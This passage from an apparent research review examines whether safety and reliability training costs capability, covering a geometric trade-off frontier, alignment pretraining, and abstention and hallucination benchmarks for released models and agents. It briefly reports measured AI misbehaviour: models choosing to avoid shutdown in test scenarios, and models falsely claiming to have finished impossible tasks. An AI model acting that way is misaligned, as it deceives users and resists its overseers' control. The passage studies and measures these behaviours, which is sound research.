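The frontier between safety and capability that Young derives applies a similar geometry to the model's internal activations. If training can shift the activations by a distance of at most B, and α is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

safety gain = cos α × capability change + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

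The table shows this calculation for B = 1. The middle columns give the results of training for safety alone, and the last column gives the largest safety gain that leaves capability unchanged.

| Angle | Safety gain, safety alone | Capability change, safety alone | Safety gain, capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | +0.50 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 150° | 1 | −0.87 | 0.50 |
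| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When the directions in weight space that most improve safety and capability are 120° apart, safety training that ignores capability reduces it by half a unit. A developer who holds capability fixed can still get 87% of the safety gain. The trade-off becomes unavoidable only when the angle is near 180°.

Young's text describes an angle α of 0° as the case in which improving safety must reduce capability. But by the paper's own formula, the safety and capability directions are identical at 0°, so improving one improves the other equally, and the hard conflict is at 180°. The same problem affects Young's "tax rate", which is cos² α for a single capability. It is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, although safety training helps capability at 60° and harms it at 120°. The tax rate correctly gives the safety gain a developer gives up by holding capability fixed, but predicting whether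 ordinary safety training will reduce a benchmark score also requires the sign of cos α.

In the theory, overlap has two sources. The first is that a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to about 2.4%, and holding all of the capabilities fixed would reduce the safety gain by only about 1%. This chance overlap shrinks as models get wider, as long as the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

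Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves, and making the model larger won't remove them. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same understanding of readers as manipulation. Measuring an overlap in models of several sizes would show which kind it is, because accidental overlap should shrink as models get larger, while overlap that comes from the tasks should level off.

Young proves the frontier but runs no experiments. The proof assumes that safety and capability behave like straight directions in activation space, that training shifts the activations only slightly, and that an average over many prompts represents the effect. The estimate of how fast accidental overlap shrinks also assumes that the model arranges unrelated features roughly at random. Young linked the theory to earlier findings after the fact, and acknowledges that any theory with an adjustable angle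 could fit them.

Weight averaging may work well but not perfectly because it follows a straight line between two models, while the best possible trade-off is a curve that bulges beyond that line. Using different averaging ratios for different layers could bring the result closer to the curve.

Young calculates that a rank-8 LoRA update in 4,096 dimensions should disturb a typical capability by only about 0.2%, which is consistent with an earlier report that LoRA safety training caused a loss of less than 1%. The calculation assumes that capabilities point in random directions relative to the update. The LoRA run in which Qwen lost 35 points on IFEval shows that a real update can depart far from that assumption.

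### Reasoning models and pre-training

Safety training may harm reasoning models more than others. Young cites *Safety Tax* (2025), by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, as evidence that safety training degrades reasoning more than other capabilities. Young suggests this is because reasoning shares more of its internal machinery with safety-related computation. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring the relevant angles.

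Developers can also try to shape a model's behavior before post-training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. With the added documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which they had written no documents. The benefit lasted through SFT and DPO.

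The researchers also tried adding the documents only in midtraining (roughly the last tenth of pre-training) or in a short extra stage after it. The table gives scores after identical post-training. The average covers seven tests, four of which are in the table. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| Synthetic documents | Average | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA |
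|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% |
| Throughout pre-training | 45% | 51% | 74% | 30% | 55% |
| Midtraining only | 47% | 47% | 83% | 37% | 58% |
| Extra stage at the end | 47% | 47% | 83% | 36% | 63% |

Scores fell by 2 to 4 points on average, but the skills affected depended on when the model saw the documents. Adding them throughout training mostly lowered scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA, while adding them late lowered MMLU by 6 points and left school mathematics about the same. Half the text in the extra stage was repeated from midtraining, as in other replay methods, but the MMLU score still fell.

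Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, and adding documents throughout also changed the order of the other training data, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also note that the developers of the ordinary web text had tuned it to do well on these four tests, so almost any replacement or addition might lower the scores. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, and no synthetic documents, averaged 48%.

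## What released models show

Most of the experiments so far compared models before and after a known change in training. Companies disclose much less about how they train commercial models, so the evidence on these models is mainly test scores for the finished products. The scores show whether models that make fewer errors also give fewer right answers, but they seldom show what caused the difference.

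### Nearly equal accuracy, very different errors

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22%. On a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, the older model would rank slightly higher. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong.

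Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, so only about 4% of the answers it no longer gave were right. Its lower accuracy is also poor evidence of lost knowledge, because it would need to get only about 4% of the questions it declined right to match o4-mini.

The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives SimpleQA results for seven models without web access. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

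| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. On this test, both gave slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the models they replaced. Neither declined many questions, so the large change in abstention occurred only in the smaller models.

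Models that often declined to answer were not always reliable when they did answer. The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, declined more questions than any other, yet only 26% of the answers it gave were right, about the same as for o4-mini.

An update can also make both measures slightly worse. In October 2025, OpenAI changed how GPT-5 handles sensitive conversations. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of right answers on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44%, and the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. The direction matches what Ibrahim and colleagues found when they trained models to be warmer, but the change is much smaller. With about 4,000 questions, chance could explain the 2-point drop more easily than the 3-point rise.

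### Gains where OpenAI aimed its training

OpenAI disclosed that it trained gpt-5-thinking on some tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or left out something it needed, such as the image a question was about. These tasks resemble the unanswerable mathematics problems that Song and colleagues added to RLVR.

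OpenAI reports large improvements over o3 on tests that closely matched these situations. The share of deceptive responses, such as claiming to have finished an impossible task, fell from 47% to 17% in coding, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images.

The improvement was smaller on *AbstentionBench*, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions. The model declined 53% of them, up from 44%. OpenAI's figure does not include how often the model wrongly declined answerable questions, so it doesn't show whether those errors also increased.

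Factual accuracy shows a similar contrast. OpenAI says it focused especially on reducing errors in answers to complex, open-ended questions. On such questions from two public collections, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models had web access. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%, a reduction of about an eighth.

OpenAI also tested the models with web access on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 78% fewer responses contained a major error. A language model graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of the claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the grader was more often right. However, the results include error rates but not counts of true claims, so some of the improvement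 could come from answers with fewer claims.

### Knowledge and errors on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* compares models from different companies. Jackson and colleagues ask every model the same questions without tools, and tell it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

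The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (81% of the remaining 61%), and Grok 4 to about 39%.

Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, introduced a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. In the results for 1 November 2026, a different model led on each measure: Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, at 54.

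The missing figures for two of these models can be calculated from the published ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so 22% of its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its responses were right and 5% were wrong. The table compares both with the highest-scoring model at launch, which was tested on the older questions.

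| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Both newer models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the best model from a year earlier, even though the revised test is harder for most models. Capability and reliability therefore improved together across generations.

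Choosing between the two newer models still involves a trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon. About 35% of Claude's additional answers were right, so it scores higher if the confidence threshold for answering is below 35%, and Carbon scores higher if it is above. The net score uses a threshold of 50%, so it favors Carbon. A user who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer Claude.

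Gemini 4 Argon seems more cautious. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most about 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, Argon therefore got at most about 49% of the questions right, roughly 10 points fewer than Carbon. It answered between 2% and 4% of the questions wrong, so it gave at most about 3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Carbon.

### Successive models from one company

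Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences between them. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, had an accuracy of 53%, significantly higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for both models. The newer model made fewer errors overall because it answered more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to decline a question when it lacked the correct answer.

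Wrong answers fell from about 41% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 5% for the later Gemini 4 Carbon, while right answers rose from 53% to about 59%, though on the revised questions.

OpenAI made a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At maximum reasoning effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that, unlike in some other models, the improvement did not reduce accuracy. If both models answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, Sol would give wrong answers to about 37 of the other 40, and Astra to about 20.

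These cases are hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of right answers lost to wrong answers avoided. They don't show that abstention training loses no right answers, because a newer model may also have more knowledge. Published accuracy gives only the net result, so the extra knowledge can hide right answers lost to excessive caution.

### When a better model gets a worse rate

The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself, because a model can get a very low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues launched was 1%, for a small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

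The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Claude Fable 5.1 gave 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the other 10 responses were partly right or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was 69%, because 22 of the 32 responses that weren't right were wrong. If an otherwise identical model answered those 10 questions correctly, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 100% because every response that wasn't right would be wrong.

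This affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the total weight and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%. In the example, the improvement raises the accuracy component from 6.8 points to 7.8 but lowers the hallucination component from about 1.6 points to 0, so the combined score falls from about 8.4 to 7.8.

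Still, the index partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for the main benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses. It also includes a test of office software tasks, worth 5% of the index, that gives no credit for a task if the model does something forbidden. One of the company's tests outside the index counts a data analysis question as solved only if all five attempts succeed (pass^5). But HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions worth 10% of the index, still scores only right answers.

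### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Rabanser and colleagues made the most thorough comparison for agents, testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Nearly half of its 50 tasks contained errors, so the team used only the 26 that other researchers had verified.

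The researchers calculated twelve measures covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with sampling randomness turned off where possible. They also gave the agents five reworded versions of each task, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

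Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with tool failures and format changes, but some failed when the instructions were merely reworded.

Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA it separated successes from failures no better than before, and in some of the newest models it did so less well. An operator could therefore estimate more accurately how many tasks will fail, but would have no better idea which ones to check. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, while consistency and discrimination received less attention. This is plausible, but the study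 has no information about how the models were trained.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. The score may understate progress because most models were already close to the maximum on resistance to failed tools and resistance to changed formats, which together make up two-ninths of it.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs vary more. Part of the difference could also come from their measure of consistency, which gives full marks for failing a task every time. A small model that always solves the same 20 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest would score higher on consistency than a larger model that solves 60 tasks 80% of the time and never solves the other 40,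 even though the larger model solves an average of 48 tasks per run.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20% | 48% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.62 |
| Succeeds five times out of five | 20% | 20% |

The larger model solves as many tasks five times in a row as the small model does, and more than twice as many on an average attempt, but its consistency score is much lower. A larger model can therefore be less consistent without having become worse at anything. The small model does have the advantage that its operator can learn which 20 tasks to give it.

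How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to a programmer who reviews its changes, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that it would be unacceptable without supervision.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate training

Two released models usually differ in several ways. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, gives some idea of how large the other effects can be. The table shows average hallucination rates.

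| Difference | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Size: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| Version: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| Reasoning: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-thinking | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| Web search: GPT-5.2-thinking without and with it | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Web search: Claude Opus 4.5 without and with it | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Moving to a newer version reduced the rate by 13 points, about as much as moving from the smallest GPT-5 to the full-sized one, but less than adding web search did. GPT-5.2-thinking had a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with it. In programming, however, Claude's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% when it could search.

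Reasoning effort can change a model's results even when its weights stay the same. On the part of *HalluWorld* (2026) set in a simulated computer terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79.2% of the questions right without extended thinking and 86.2% with the maximum amount. More reasoning did not always help GPT-5.5 recognize questions that it lacked the information to answer. It got the most right at its "high" setting (84.3%), but it did worse at the low, medium and highest settings than with no reasoning. A company could therefore change a model's reliability by changing the default setting, without further training.

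A model's size affects how much it knows as well as how it behaves. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that these two open-weight models have higher error rates than o4-mini and attributes this to their size, since smaller models know less about the world. A single abstention rate is not enough to describe a model, because the rate can vary widely with the questions. In OpenAI's tests, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, declined about 2% of the questions on SimpleQA but about 31% on PersonQA, which asks for facts about people.

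The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini has the same limits. The rise in abstention from 1% to 52% is too large to be measurement error, and training is the most likely cause. But the two models may also differ in size, base model and training data, so the 2-point difference in accuracy does not measure how much the additional abstention reduced accuracy.

Measuring that loss would require testing versions of one model from before and after the relevant stage of training, with the same tools and reasoning effort, and getting a forced-answer score for each. Outside researchers can run this test on Olmo 3, but only the developer can run it on most commercial models.
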